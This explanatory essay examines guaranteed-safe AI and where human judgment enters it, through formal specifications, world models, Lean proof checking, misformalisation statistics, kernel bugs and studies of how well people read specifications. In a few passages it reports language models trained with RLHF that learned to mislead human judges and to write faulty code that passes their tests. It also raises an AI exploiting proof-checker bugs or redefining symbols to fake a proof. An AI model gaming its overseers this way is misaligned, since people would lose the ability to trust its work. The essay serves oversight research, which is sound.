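# Formal specifications and world models as the place where human judgment enters guaranteed-safe AI

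## What guaranteed-safe AI proposes, and the objection that it only moves the burden

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for making powerful AI systems safe by mathematical proof. Before the AI can act, separate software checks its plan, program or single action, and lets it through only with a proof that it follows a written safety rule, or a bound on the probability that it breaks the rule. The proof always refers to a mathematical description of the AI's surroundings. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gave the family its name. Several of its 17 authors, who include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, had been working separately on similar designs. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) listed "guaranteed safety by design" as a research area.

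### Where judging outputs runs out

Most training and supervision of AI relies on output evaluation, in which people, or models trained on people's ratings, judge individual answers or actions, and developers train the AI towards what the judges approve. This works as long as the judges can tell good outputs from bad ones. Once they cannot, training pushes the AI towards outputs that merely look right.

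Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard form of such training). They trained two small language models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs, on reward signals that imitate human approval. They then paid people to judge the results, allowing three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. After training, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, depending on the set-up, while correctness barely changed. In one question-answering set-up, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. For programming, the researchers had noticed that human judges write only a couple of simple tests per program, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. It learned to write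 faulty programs that passed the judges' tests. The models are tiny by 2026 standards and the judges were in a hurry, so the percentages don't carry over to current systems, but the mechanism can, because it requires only judges who can be fooled.

Newer measurements use stronger models. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 safety-relevant items, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe. Committees of three raters were right 62.5% of the time, against 65.3% for an AI model. The researchers had picked tasks that models find hard, so these figures don't estimate how well people do in general. More worryingly, on the items that the model got wrong, committees that saw three candidate answers from an AI assistant were right only 20.6% of the time, against 36.7% for unaided committees. The comparison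 is observational, but it suggests that assistance can lead people to make the same mistakes as the model. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found a wider gap on 952 test items, where the majority vote of human raters was right 49.9% of the time and GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, was right 68.9% of the time.

Those raters were recruited online, but experts also miss many errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites controlled trials in which peer reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors that experimenters had planted in manuscripts. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal review overlooked a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven mathematics preprints the company released, although the main conclusions survived. An AI-based checking tool found the mistakes,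 and experts could then confirm them.

One response is to keep evaluating outputs but strengthen the judge. Researchers call this scalable oversight. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) defines it as the question of whether a bounded overseer with far fewer resources can evaluate and steer a more capable system. The usual method is to break a hard question into pieces small enough for a person to judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) objects that existing protocols assume one person can judge each piece clearly and correctly, when experts still disagree about some pieces, such as how much a given experiment tells us about whether an AI is scheming.

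In guaranteed-safe AI, people judge the formal specification and the world model, and a program rather than a person checks the AI's outputs against them.

### One thermostat and the parts around it

The parts are easiest to see in a simple system that isn't AI. *HyLTL* (2013), a paper about a logic for systems that mix continuous change with switching, describes a thermostat small enough to check by hand. The room's temperature, *x* degrees, changes at the rate −0.2*x* when the heater is off and 30 − 0.2*x* when it is on. These two equations are the world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The controller may turn the heater on once the room is below 19 degrees and must do so before the temperature falls below 17. It may turn the heater off above 21 and must do so by 23.

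The specification, a mathematical statement of which behaviours or effects are acceptable, is **G**(*x* ≥ 15 ∧ *x* ≤ 25). **G** means "at every moment", so the formula requires the room to stay between 15 and 25 degrees for ever.

A proof can establish that the specification holds for ever, which watching the room cannot. It does this through a narrower claim, called an invariant, that the temperature is always between 17 and 23. Suppose the room starts in that range. When the heater is off, the temperature falls, so it cannot pass 23, and the controller turns the heater on by the time it reaches 17. When the heater is on, the temperature rises (the rate is positive for anything under 150 degrees), and the controller turns the heater off by the time it reaches 23. Since this range lies inside the specified range of 15 to 25, the specification holds at every moment. The certificate is this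 argument written out formally, and the verifier is the program that checks it.

The verifier checks a certificate the same way wherever it came from. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026), a language model proposes the invariant for a chemical reaction whose temperature must stay at or below a maximum, and a theorem prover checks it. This approach is attractive for AI safety because finding a proof may take an AI that nobody understands or trusts, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a formal proof. Those lines are the only part of the verification that people need to understand, even if the AI itself remains a black box.

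In the first equation, the room cools towards zero degrees when the heater is off, which implicitly sets the outside temperature to zero all year. On a 30-degree day, the real room would warm past 25 with the heater off. The proof would still be valid for the modelled room, but it would not apply to the real one. A thermometer that reads three degrees low would also break the guarantee, because the controller would let the room reach 26 before switching the heater off. And if somebody stores medicine there that spoils at 20 degrees, the specification itself was wrong from the start. These assumptions all belong to the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold but that the proof itself does not establish.

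A more careful modeller can make some of it explicit. *Parametric Systems* (2019) treats a similar temperature controller but makes the outside influence a parameter, *f*, so that with the heater off the temperature drifts towards *f*. The method can then derive conditions on the parameters under which safety holds. It is easy to guess that the room stays within the upper limit if *f* never exceeds that limit. Somebody still has to judge from climate records whether this condition will hold.

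Guarantees can also be probabilistic, and knowing less about the world then measurably weakens them. *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* (2021) bounds the probability that the temperatures of three rooms, subject to random disturbance, stay between 17 and 29 degrees over 15 minutes. The guaranteed probability is at least 0.875 when the equations are known, but drops to 0.80 when only sampled data are available, and that lower bound holds with 99% confidence.

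### What the definition asks for

Dalrymple and colleagues call a system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, produced by a world model, a specification and a verifier, that meets three criteria:

1. The specification encodes societal risk criteria, which collective deliberation should ideally determine.
2. The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the AI system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. This can be a proof, a bound on a probability, or an estimate that provably converges as computation increases.
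3. The world model covers all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the specification and, where feasible, over-approximates them conservatively, meaning that it allows everything the real system can do and possibly more.

Only the second of these is a job for a computer. The first is political. For the thermostat, the question is who chose 25 degrees, and how often the room may exceed it before the people inside have grounds for complaint. The third is a claim about reality, and a very broad one when the system is more complex than a heater.

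The paper's appendix gives a formal version. A policy π describes the AI from the outside, mapping each history of observations and actions to a probability distribution over next actions. A world model *m* maps each state of the world and action to a *set* of probability distributions over what happens next. It uses a set because some uncertainty is Knightian, meaning that no single probability fits it. A specification ψ assigns each pair (π, *m*) a number between 0 and 1, which the verifier computes or estimates. The system qualifies if the result lies in "some permissible set". The definition leaves people to choose that set, as well as ψ and *m*. Because the formula uses *m* in place of the real world, somebody also has to judge whether *m* describes the world fairly.

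Guaranteeing outcomes requires a world model, despite the trouble it brings, because without one a proof can only cover relations between inputs and outputs. "The heater never turns on when the reading is above 21 degrees" is such a relation, and it can be verified from the controller alone. "The room never gets hotter than 25 degrees" relates inputs to outcomes, so verifying it also requires knowing about the heater, the walls and the weather. Nearly everything that people fear from AI is an outcome. For example, a chemical formula is harmless as an output on a screen, but it can lead to harm if someone makes the substance.

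Nora Ammann, a co-author, stressed in an interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, that it is best to think of this world model as separate from any picture of the world an AI may have inside it. The world model is in effect a document that people other than the developers can read and dispute.

### "Moved it around a bit"

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the widely used software-testing library Hypothesis, put the central objection in a short talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024). Hatfield-Dodds argued that the proponents of guaranteed-safe AI haven't solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit", because they now have to convince a sceptic that the world model matches the real world closely enough and that the verification is sound. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time directly on threat modelling, asking what could go wrong and why one should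 or shouldn't expect it. In the same talk, Hatfield-Dodds endorsed formal verification as part of a portfolio and criticised papers that over-claim.

Andrew Dickson makes the same point at greater length in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), using the example of the lander that carried the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers used a verification tool to establish that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs. By one analysis, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions. The proof did not reduce the other four fifths, which involve the physical process of landing on a planet.

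Proponents reply that any strategy for safe AI rests on beliefs about the real world that could be false, and Dalrymple and colleagues write that "a world model simply makes these assumptions explicit". For example, if a self-driving car covers a million miles without trouble, one may infer a low failure rate only by assuming that other drivers will keep behaving as they did during the test. They may well drive more aggressively once they are used to such cars. A test report need not mention this assumption, but a developer who has to write down a model of other drivers makes it explicit, so a regulator can challenge it. Ammann repeats the argument in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) and adds that it is not clear that the approach needs more assumptions than its rivals, or more contentious ones.

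This reply only partly answers the objection that guaranteed-safe AI moves the problem. It shows that output evaluation and testing have no advantage just because their assumptions are hidden, but not that anyone can get the explicit assumptions right. Even an explicit assumption can be easy to miss, like the zero-degree weather in the thermostat example. Auditors can also dispute only what is written down, and the worst errors in a model may be things that nobody thought to include. Hatfield-Dodds could accept the whole reply and still prefer threat modelling, which has a lower standard to meet because it doesn't promise a guarantee.

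The two sides partly agree on scope. Ammann accepts that the approach suits domains with a solid scientific understanding, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and does not expect it to produce safe chatbots. In a comment under her post, Hatfield-Dodds objected that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when discussing feasibility, but about the urgent need for guarantees on frontier AI when discussing importance. The comment also called the agenda vaporware. Another reader thought that was unfair because the paper was less than a year old and test projects were under way through ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. A third, who works on guaranteed-safe AI, more or less accepted that the approach moves the problem, but saw this as a benefit. This reader argued that the proofs confine error to the gap between model and world and the gap between specification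 and intention, and that knowing where to look for errors is very valuable.

Whether it is worth a lot depends on three questions that the exchange tends to run together, and the answers could well differ.

Guaranteed-safe AI may reduce the total amount of human judgment needed, because some of that judgment can be reused. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the effort of writing a good specification to be spread over many uses, since the same specification can serve for one AI system after another, while testing has to start again with each. The equations for the room can likewise be reused for every controller installed there. But the third criterion is demanding, and modeling all the relevant effects of a capable AI could require more judgment than evaluating its outputs directly.

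The proponents' best argument that a specification or world model is easier to check than an AI's outputs is an analogy with chess. The rules of chess are far simpler than any program that plays it well, so a person can check a statement of the rules without being able to follow the play. The proponents suggest that the world may often be like this, but concede that it is an empirical question for each domain. It also helps their case that Wen's judges faced outputs that training had shaped to win their approval, while a differential equation written by an engineer has not been shaped that way, though this advantage shrinks if an AI writes the equation.

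An error in a world model can do more damage than a rater's error. A rater who accepts a bad answer has, in the simplest case, let through only that answer, while an engineer who overlooks the zero-degree assumption has overlooked it for every action the verifier approves under that model, in every building that uses it. However, raters' errors are not always isolated, since a trained model can exploit a weakness they all share, and a mistake in a shared equation can be found once and corrected everywhere.

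## What machine-checked proof takes off people's hands: the evidence from mathematics

Mathematicians already work under the division of labour proposed for guaranteed-safe AI. In 2026, AI systems produced proofs millions of lines long, too long for anyone to read, and mathematicians accepted several because a program had checked every step. These cases show what people still have to judge when a program does the checking, and how often they misjudge it.

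### How a proof assistant divides the work

A proof assistant is software for writing mathematics in a formal language that a computer can check. All the cases below use Lean, mostly with Mathlib, a library of definitions and theorems that human experts have reviewed. A user first writes a statement, with "sorry" as a placeholder for the missing proof. A person or an AI then tries to supply the proof, and may use any means, including guesswork, huge searches or programs that generate proofs. Lean turns the result into a proof term, an expression that spells out every logical step. Lean's kernel, a comparatively small program, checks those steps against the rules of Lean's logic.

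In principle, only Lean's kernel has to be correct. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, describes the layer that turns users' text into proof terms as untrusted by design, since an attacker could bypass it anyway. A reader who trusts the kernel can therefore skip the proof, but still has to read the statement and the definitions it depends on. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement somebody intended.

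Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. Level 0 gives no quantitative guarantee. Levels 1 to 5 are tests, ranging from ad hoc trials to automated tools that look inside the system for ways to break it. From level 6 on, the testing would eventually cover every possible input if it ran forever, and at level 8 there is also a known limit on how much a finite run has missed. A level 9 verifier gives a sound bound on the probability of failure, and a formal proof that this probability is zero relative to the world model counts as such a bound. Level 10 adds that the proof must be short enough for people to read and check. Dalrymple and colleagues call for level 8 or higher, and accept level 9 for formal proofs. A Lean proof of several million lines is at level 9, which doesn't require people to read it.

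### Four questions to ask of a checked proof

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, around 45% of them with some Lean code. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, responded with a guide to what such code establishes, the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). It sets out four questions:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
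2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that exact statement?
4. Is the proof valid?

Answering the last three questions mostly takes computing power, sometimes a lot of it. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard's computer ran out of memory. Buzzard refused to vouch for anything until Anthropic lent a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The third question matters because an AI could redefine a symbol somewhere in its code so that a theorem looks like the intended one but means something else. A tool called comparator guards against this by comparing the proved theorem with a separate, clean copy of the statement.

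The question about matching needs a person who knows both the mathematics and Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. Buzzard offers this formal version:

∀ *a b c n* : ℕ, *n* ≥ 3 → *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*

The statement is false, although it looks right, because the natural numbers ℕ in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It still compiles because it is well formed, but a proof of it would not.

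A misstatement that makes a theorem false can't hurt anyone who waits for a proof, but one that makes it too easy to prove can. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example of each, using the extreme value theorem, which says that a continuous function on a non-empty compact set (for real numbers, a closed and bounded one) reaches its highest value somewhere in the set. One version omits the condition that the set must not be empty, which makes it false, so the kernel will reject any attempted proof. The other reverses the order of two phrases. Instead of requiring one point *x* where the function is at least as high as it is at every point *y*, it requires that for every *y* there is some *x* where the function is at least as high. Taking *x* = *y* proves this in one step. The kernel will correctly accept the proof, and a reader who sees only the theorem's name and a tick will believe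 that the extreme value theorem has been proved.

A proof requirement therefore screens out statements that are too strong but lets through statements that are too weak. Weak ones are easy to find. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that come with Lean code, Buzzard counts around 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. One of these papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. On a much smaller scale, *The Footprint Moved* (Artificial Wasteland, 2026) applies the four questions to the website's own 26 Lean files. Six checkers accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the site's pages went further than the files proved.

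### From one line to 5,600

The Riemann hypothesis was the easy case for the people checking the statement. It concerns the zeta function ζ, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of 17 million lines. The one-line statement is that if ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean has to return something everywhere, so the statement excludes that point explicitly. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted this line as part of Mathlib.

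A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct, answering Buzzard's questions one by one. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same file, and two independent tools confirmed that the final theorem was exactly Mathlib's. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors, that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that the fastest checker went through the whole proof in just over three minutes on 64 processor threads. Certifying the proof did not require understanding the argument, and the communities wrote that they look forward to mathematicians explaining its new ideas.

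The classification of finite simple groups is much harder to state. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of finite groups, which describe symmetry. The theorem says that each of them belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. A formal statement has to define every family and every exception, and most of the sporadic groups are not in Mathlib yet. Axiom Math, a company whose AI system produced a formal proof, stated the theorem in an AI-generated library called Tau Ceti. The file containing the statement imports over 250,000 lines from that library, around 5,600 of which contain the definitions that determine its meaning. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He thinks that by far the strongest evidence that the formal statement is correct is that Axiom's system managed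 to prove it.

This evidence is stronger than it sounds, because the proof partly checks the definitions. Mathematicians already knew from a proof on paper which groups the list should contain. If a slip in the code had turned one sporadic group into some other group, the real one would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and the system could not have proved it. But this check catches only slips that make the list too short. If a loose definition let in groups that don't belong, the theorem would become easier to prove, and only somebody reading the definitions would notice. An open conjecture has no proof to provide even this partial check. For example, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on over 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib.

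With Yang–Mills theory, experts did find a fault in the formal statement. OpenAI submitted a formal proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined theory. A committee of five physicists and mathematicians reported on it. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write that a computer settles whether such a proof is valid, and that the hard question is whether the theorem proved is the one announced. In an earlier update, Douglas and colleagues had described their work as comparing the definitions and the problem statement with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. They concluded that OpenAI's formal theorem was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory constructed is Yang–Mills theory. They formulated stronger tests, and the submission passed.

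The outcome was good for OpenAI, but the kernel did not contribute to it. A proof of the weak theorem would have been just as valid if the construction had turned out to be some other theory. People who knew what physicists require of a Yang–Mills theory had to notice that something was missing and then write it down.

### How often statements go wrong

The best data on such errors come from *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection led by Google DeepMind of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, many of them unsolved problems. The paper defines a misformalisation as a formal statement that does not faithfully capture the intended mathematical one, and sorts the 291 that contributors have fixed:

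| Where the error arises | Type | Example | Number fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation of an accurate, explicit source | Syntactic | A misplaced bracket puts "= ∞" inside a limit instead of after it | 9 |
| | Semantic | "All coefficients are odd" also covers the zero coefficients above a polynomial's degree | 103 |
| | Misrepresentation | The translator drops a condition that the source contains | 140 |
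| A source that leaves something unsaid | Implicit convention | The source means "for all large enough *N*" without saying so | 23 |
| A source that differs from what its author meant | Reporting | A later paper has "equal to" where an earlier one has "at most" | 15 |
| | Mathematical | The source contains a genuine mathematical error | 1 |

About 87% of these errors arose in translating a correct source. The polynomial example shows how small the mistake can be. Lean treats a polynomial as having infinitely many coefficients, all zero from some point on. Zero is even, so no polynomial met the definition, and any claim about "every such polynomial" would have been true simply because there were none.

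Expert review misses many errors. A later audit of 100 reviewed statements from the collection found 14 unfaithful ones, and the paper gives this as a lower bound. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning without becoming easier, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) reports a higher rate. It covers 50 theorems from this leading journal, which people formalised and reviewed by hand before AI models checked them for misformalisations. The models found mistakes in 11. For another seven, they found that the published theorem itself was false without a missing assumption, usually a trivial one. Nobody has found a further error in the 50 since their release.

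So specialists writing about their own subject, with review, got between one in seven and one in five statements wrong, which suggests that even a short formal text is hard to get right. The likely consequences are less worrying in the audit of *Formal Conjectures*, where only 3 of the 14 errors were dangerous, meaning that they might let a proof succeed too easily.

Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* have several ways to find errors besides rereading. They test each new definition by proving small facts that should follow from it, and these facts make up more than a third of the collection. They also use automated provers to try to both prove and disprove the open problems. When a prover succeeds, it is usually because someone misstated the problem.

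AI review is less dependable when the AI is reviewing its own statements. In *AI4SLT*, Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026) formalised a large part of statistical learning theory with Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, producing about 30,000 lines with around 500 hours of human supervision. Three false statements survived repeated rounds of the AI's own review. One of them used a rectangle as an upper bound on the area under a curve that could rise above it. The AI kept failing to prove these statements and proposed increasingly drastic restructuring of the proofs, until a human constructed counterexamples. The kernel never accepted a proof of a false claim, but its rejections did not show whether a statement was false or just hard to prove. Zhang and colleagues now recommend that people review every statement before anyone attempts a proof, and treat repeated failure as a reason to re-examine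 the statement.

Errors can also build up in a library. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), AI agents that inherited a wrong statement tended to work around it instead of correcting it. This led to more unfaithful statements, and human experts had to repair the original and have the agents redo everything that depended on it. *M2F* (2026), a system for formalising whole textbooks, makes a human audit the only test of whether a statement is faithful, on the grounds that AI reviewers can share the blind spots of the AI that wrote it. The audit led to no changes in that project's textbooks, though, so AI translation can be very good.

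A theoretical result gives reason to doubt that software will ever take over this step completely. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is harder in general than any computational problem, including the halting problem (deciding whether a given program will ever stop), which no algorithm can solve. This counts against a translator that works for every text and whose output nobody needs to inspect, though a person or an AI could still translate a particular theorem correctly.

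Bastounis and colleagues also show that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to the proof OpenAI wrote in English. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know whether the English proof is right. It is less serious for a safety guarantee, which needs only some valid proof of the right statement. According to *Formal Conjectures*, OpenAI used the collection's existing Navier–Stokes statement with only technical adaptations, so its AI did not write the statement it proved.

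### What remains to be trusted in the checker

The trusted base of a Lean proof includes the statement and its definitions, Lean's logic, the kernel that implements that logic, and the compiler and hardware used to run the kernel. The logic is the least worrying of these. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) builds on earlier work showing that Lean's logic is free of contradiction if standard set theory, extended with an assumption about very large infinite sets, is too.

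On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. The proof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. When the kernel processed a certain kind of nested data type, it dropped some of the type's parameters before checking them, so a malformed expression there could go unnoticed. Three days later, another user reduced the exploit to a short proof of "False". Anything follows from a contradiction, so a kernel that accepts this proof can be made to accept any statement. De Moura's team released a fix within an hour of that report. Until then, the bug could be exploited even when people used comparator, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026).

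Independent checkers are supposed to catch this, but a week-old version of the main one, nanoda, also accepted the Collatz proof. It had an unrelated bug, and the proof was built to exploit both bugs. Lawrence Paulson, who developed the rival system Isabelle, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He wants kernels to be smaller. Lean's kernel handles complicated data types itself, while other systems construct them from a few basic principles outside the kernel, where a mistake can't produce a contradiction. The few hundred lines of checking code that Dalrymple and colleagues have in mind fit these minimal designs better than Lean's.

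Two days after Paulson's post, de Moura reported contrary evidence. A researcher at OpenAI had searched the Lean kernel with an AI specialised in security and found several more bugs, all of which nanoda caught. The bugs came from a deliberate search, not from bogus proofs in circulation, so this evidence doesn't quite rebut Paulson, but it suggests that two checkers usually fail in different places. The Collatz proof needed two separate bugs, one of which the developers had already fixed.

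Lean's developers have since verified checkers themselves. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) presents con-leche, a checker with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, provided that the underlying set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under close human supervision. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker, though a faulty compiler could still undermine it. Because two unrelated compilers are unlikely to share a fault, the developers also translated con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. Some circularity remains, since the official Lean kernel checked con-leche's own proof. The communities that certified the Riemann proof used both versions of con-leche, among other checkers.

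AI has made all of this more urgent by making kernel bugs easier to find. An AI under pressure to deliver a proof might look for a bug instead, although Breitner, who created con-leche, has not yet seen an agent try this without being asked (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). A checker also helps only if people look at its actual output. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a bug outside the kernel that made Lean's editor show its blue ticks beside a nonsensical few-line proof. The kernel was sound, but a user who relied on the ticks would have wrongly accepted the proof.

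### Why mathematics is the favourable case

When a machine checks a mathematical proof, how much people have to check depends on the length of the statement and its definitions, and hardly at all on the length of the proof. The Riemann proof could have been ten times longer without giving people any more to read. If safety proofs work the same way, an AI could justify its plans at any length without adding to anyone's workload. Establishing that the checker can be trusted also looks manageable, because one good checker serves every theorem and several teams can work on the problem at once.

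But a theorem about prime numbers concerns only the objects its definitions describe, so once the statement is right, there is nothing else to compare it with. The thermostat proof was also valid, but it relied on an equation that a kernel can't check against the weather, so people have to do that in addition to everything they do for a theorem.

Proofs are also a weaker test of a world model than of a mathematical statement. A wrong definition in mathematics often produces a false statement, and the failure to prove it reveals the mistake. But a world model that leaves out a danger makes the safety claim easier to prove, so a successful proof is no reassurance that the model includes every danger. The proof that the room never exceeds 25 degrees succeeded with the outside temperature set to zero. If the thermostat's equations had allowed for a 30-degree day, the attempt would have failed,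 and somebody would have asked why.

Mathematicians had agreed on what the Riemann hypothesis says for over a century before anyone proved it. A specification of acceptable behaviour for a new AI system would lack that long-standing agreement. It would be closer to the Yang–Mills theorem, where the first formal version fell short and experts had to work out what was missing. Those experts at least shared a fairly settled idea of what a Yang–Mills theory is, whereas people have no comparably settled idea of "harm".

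## How formal specifications go wrong and how people check them

Software is harder to specify than mathematics, because programmers usually have to decide what they want before they can formalise it. Software specifications are also closer to what guaranteed-safe AI needs, since they describe how a system should behave.

### From an intention to a formula

Suppose a programmer wants a routine that sorts a list of whole numbers. Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, in *IronSpec* (2024), use this example to show how easily a specification can miss the point. They work in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A Dafny specification has preconditions, which state what inputs a routine must handle, and postconditions, which state what must be true of its output. A natural first attempt at sorting is a single postcondition:

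for every *i*, *out*[*i*] ≤ *out*[*i* + 1]

Many newcomers to verification specify a sorting routine by requiring only that no number in the output is larger than the one after it. This leaves out the input. Given [1, 6, 7, 2], a routine could return [1, 42, 100] or an empty list, and the verifier would still accept it as correct. The specification must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times.

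Without that condition, the specification is too weak, meaning it allows behaviour its author would reject. A specification can also be too strong and forbid behaviour its author would accept. If the people in the thermostat's room are happy with any temperature from 15 to 25 degrees, a rule that the temperature must stay between 20 and 21 would reject good controllers.

Requirements can also contradict each other. Suppose the programmer tries to repair the sorting specification by adding that the output must equal the input. A program can meet either requirement alone, but no program can meet both when the input is [2, 1].

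Finally, a specification can be precise but wrong because its writer misread the request. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list. This could mean keeping one copy of each number, which turns [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] into [1, 2, 3, 4], or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which leaves [1, 3, 4].

As with theorems, failed proofs tend to expose specifications that are too strong or contradictory, while a proof can easily succeed for one that is too weak or misread. But making a specification stricter isn't always safer, because part of it may describe the conditions under which the system must work. Goldweber and colleagues found an example in QBFT, a protocol that lets computers in an Ethereum network agree on the next block of transactions even if some of them cheat. Its specification describes what a cheating computer can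 do. One bug made this description too restrictive by stopping cheaters from copying signed approvals out of certain messages. Another made it too loose by letting them use honest computers' approvals that they had never received. A third left a related function with too few constraints. The safety proof succeeded because the errors masked one another. When the researchers corrected only the first, the proof failed, and they could construct a violation of the protocol's central safety property.

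### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications, like verifiers, on a scale:

| Level | What serves as the specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A pool of human judges, who go by their intuitions and preferences |
| 2 | Rules in ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets |
| 3 | Hand-written formulas for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise |
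| 4 | A logical formula in which uninterpreted neural networks stand for some human concepts |
| 5 | A formula made of parts that an AI wrote and people audited |
| 6 | Hand-written formulas for comprehensive safety properties, which take a lot of effort to formalise |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts |

The order reflects how much safety each kind of specification would provide if people got it right, regardless of how likely that is. Level 1 is output evaluation. The thermostat and the sorting routine are at level 3. One of the paper's near-term proposals, a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, presumably belongs there too. At level 4, the formula might require that nobody is harmed, but a reader would learn little from it, because a neural network would determine what counts as harm. Level 5 would spare people most of the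 writing, but it relies entirely on their ability to audit what an AI wrote.

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that it can be easier to specify a whole system than its parts. For example, nobody knows how to write a formula for correctly recognising a pedestrian in an image, but engineers can formalise what it means for a car to drive safely.

Even level 3 takes a lot of work. *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that two computer scientists needed about 220 hours to write specifications for 50 entry-level programs, or more than four hours each.

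### What people notice when they read a specification

Developers usually check a specification by reading it. According to Goldweber and colleagues, they argue that careful inspection is feasible because specifications are short compared with the code and the proof. Researchers who use formal logic to describe robots' behaviour often call their formulas "interpretable". In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) examined 25 papers that made this claim and found that none had tested the claim on people other than the paper's own authors.

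So Siu and colleagues at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran a test themselves. They used signal temporal logic, which adds time windows to formulas like the thermostat's. For example, **G**[473, 490](*v* ≥ 3.31) means that the speed *v* must be at least 3.31 at every moment from 473 to 490. They recruited 62 participants from the general public and from formal-methods research groups. Participants saw the starting position of a simple game of capture the flag and a specification for the blue team's movements. To win, blue had to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into red players, who never moved. Participants chose one of three answers: every plan that fits the specification wins, no plan fits it, or some plan that fits it loses. The researchers paid them for each correct answer.

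On average, participants got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned toward that answer. They judged most of the valid specifications correctly but misjudged most of those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people looked for one winning plan and then stopped, without checking whether every permitted plan would win. That habit would be a problem for a safety auditor, who has to notice when a specification is too weak.

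Translating the symbols into English or arranging them as a decision tree made no significant difference, although participants preferred the English. The 13 people who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were very confident, and no less so when they were wrong.

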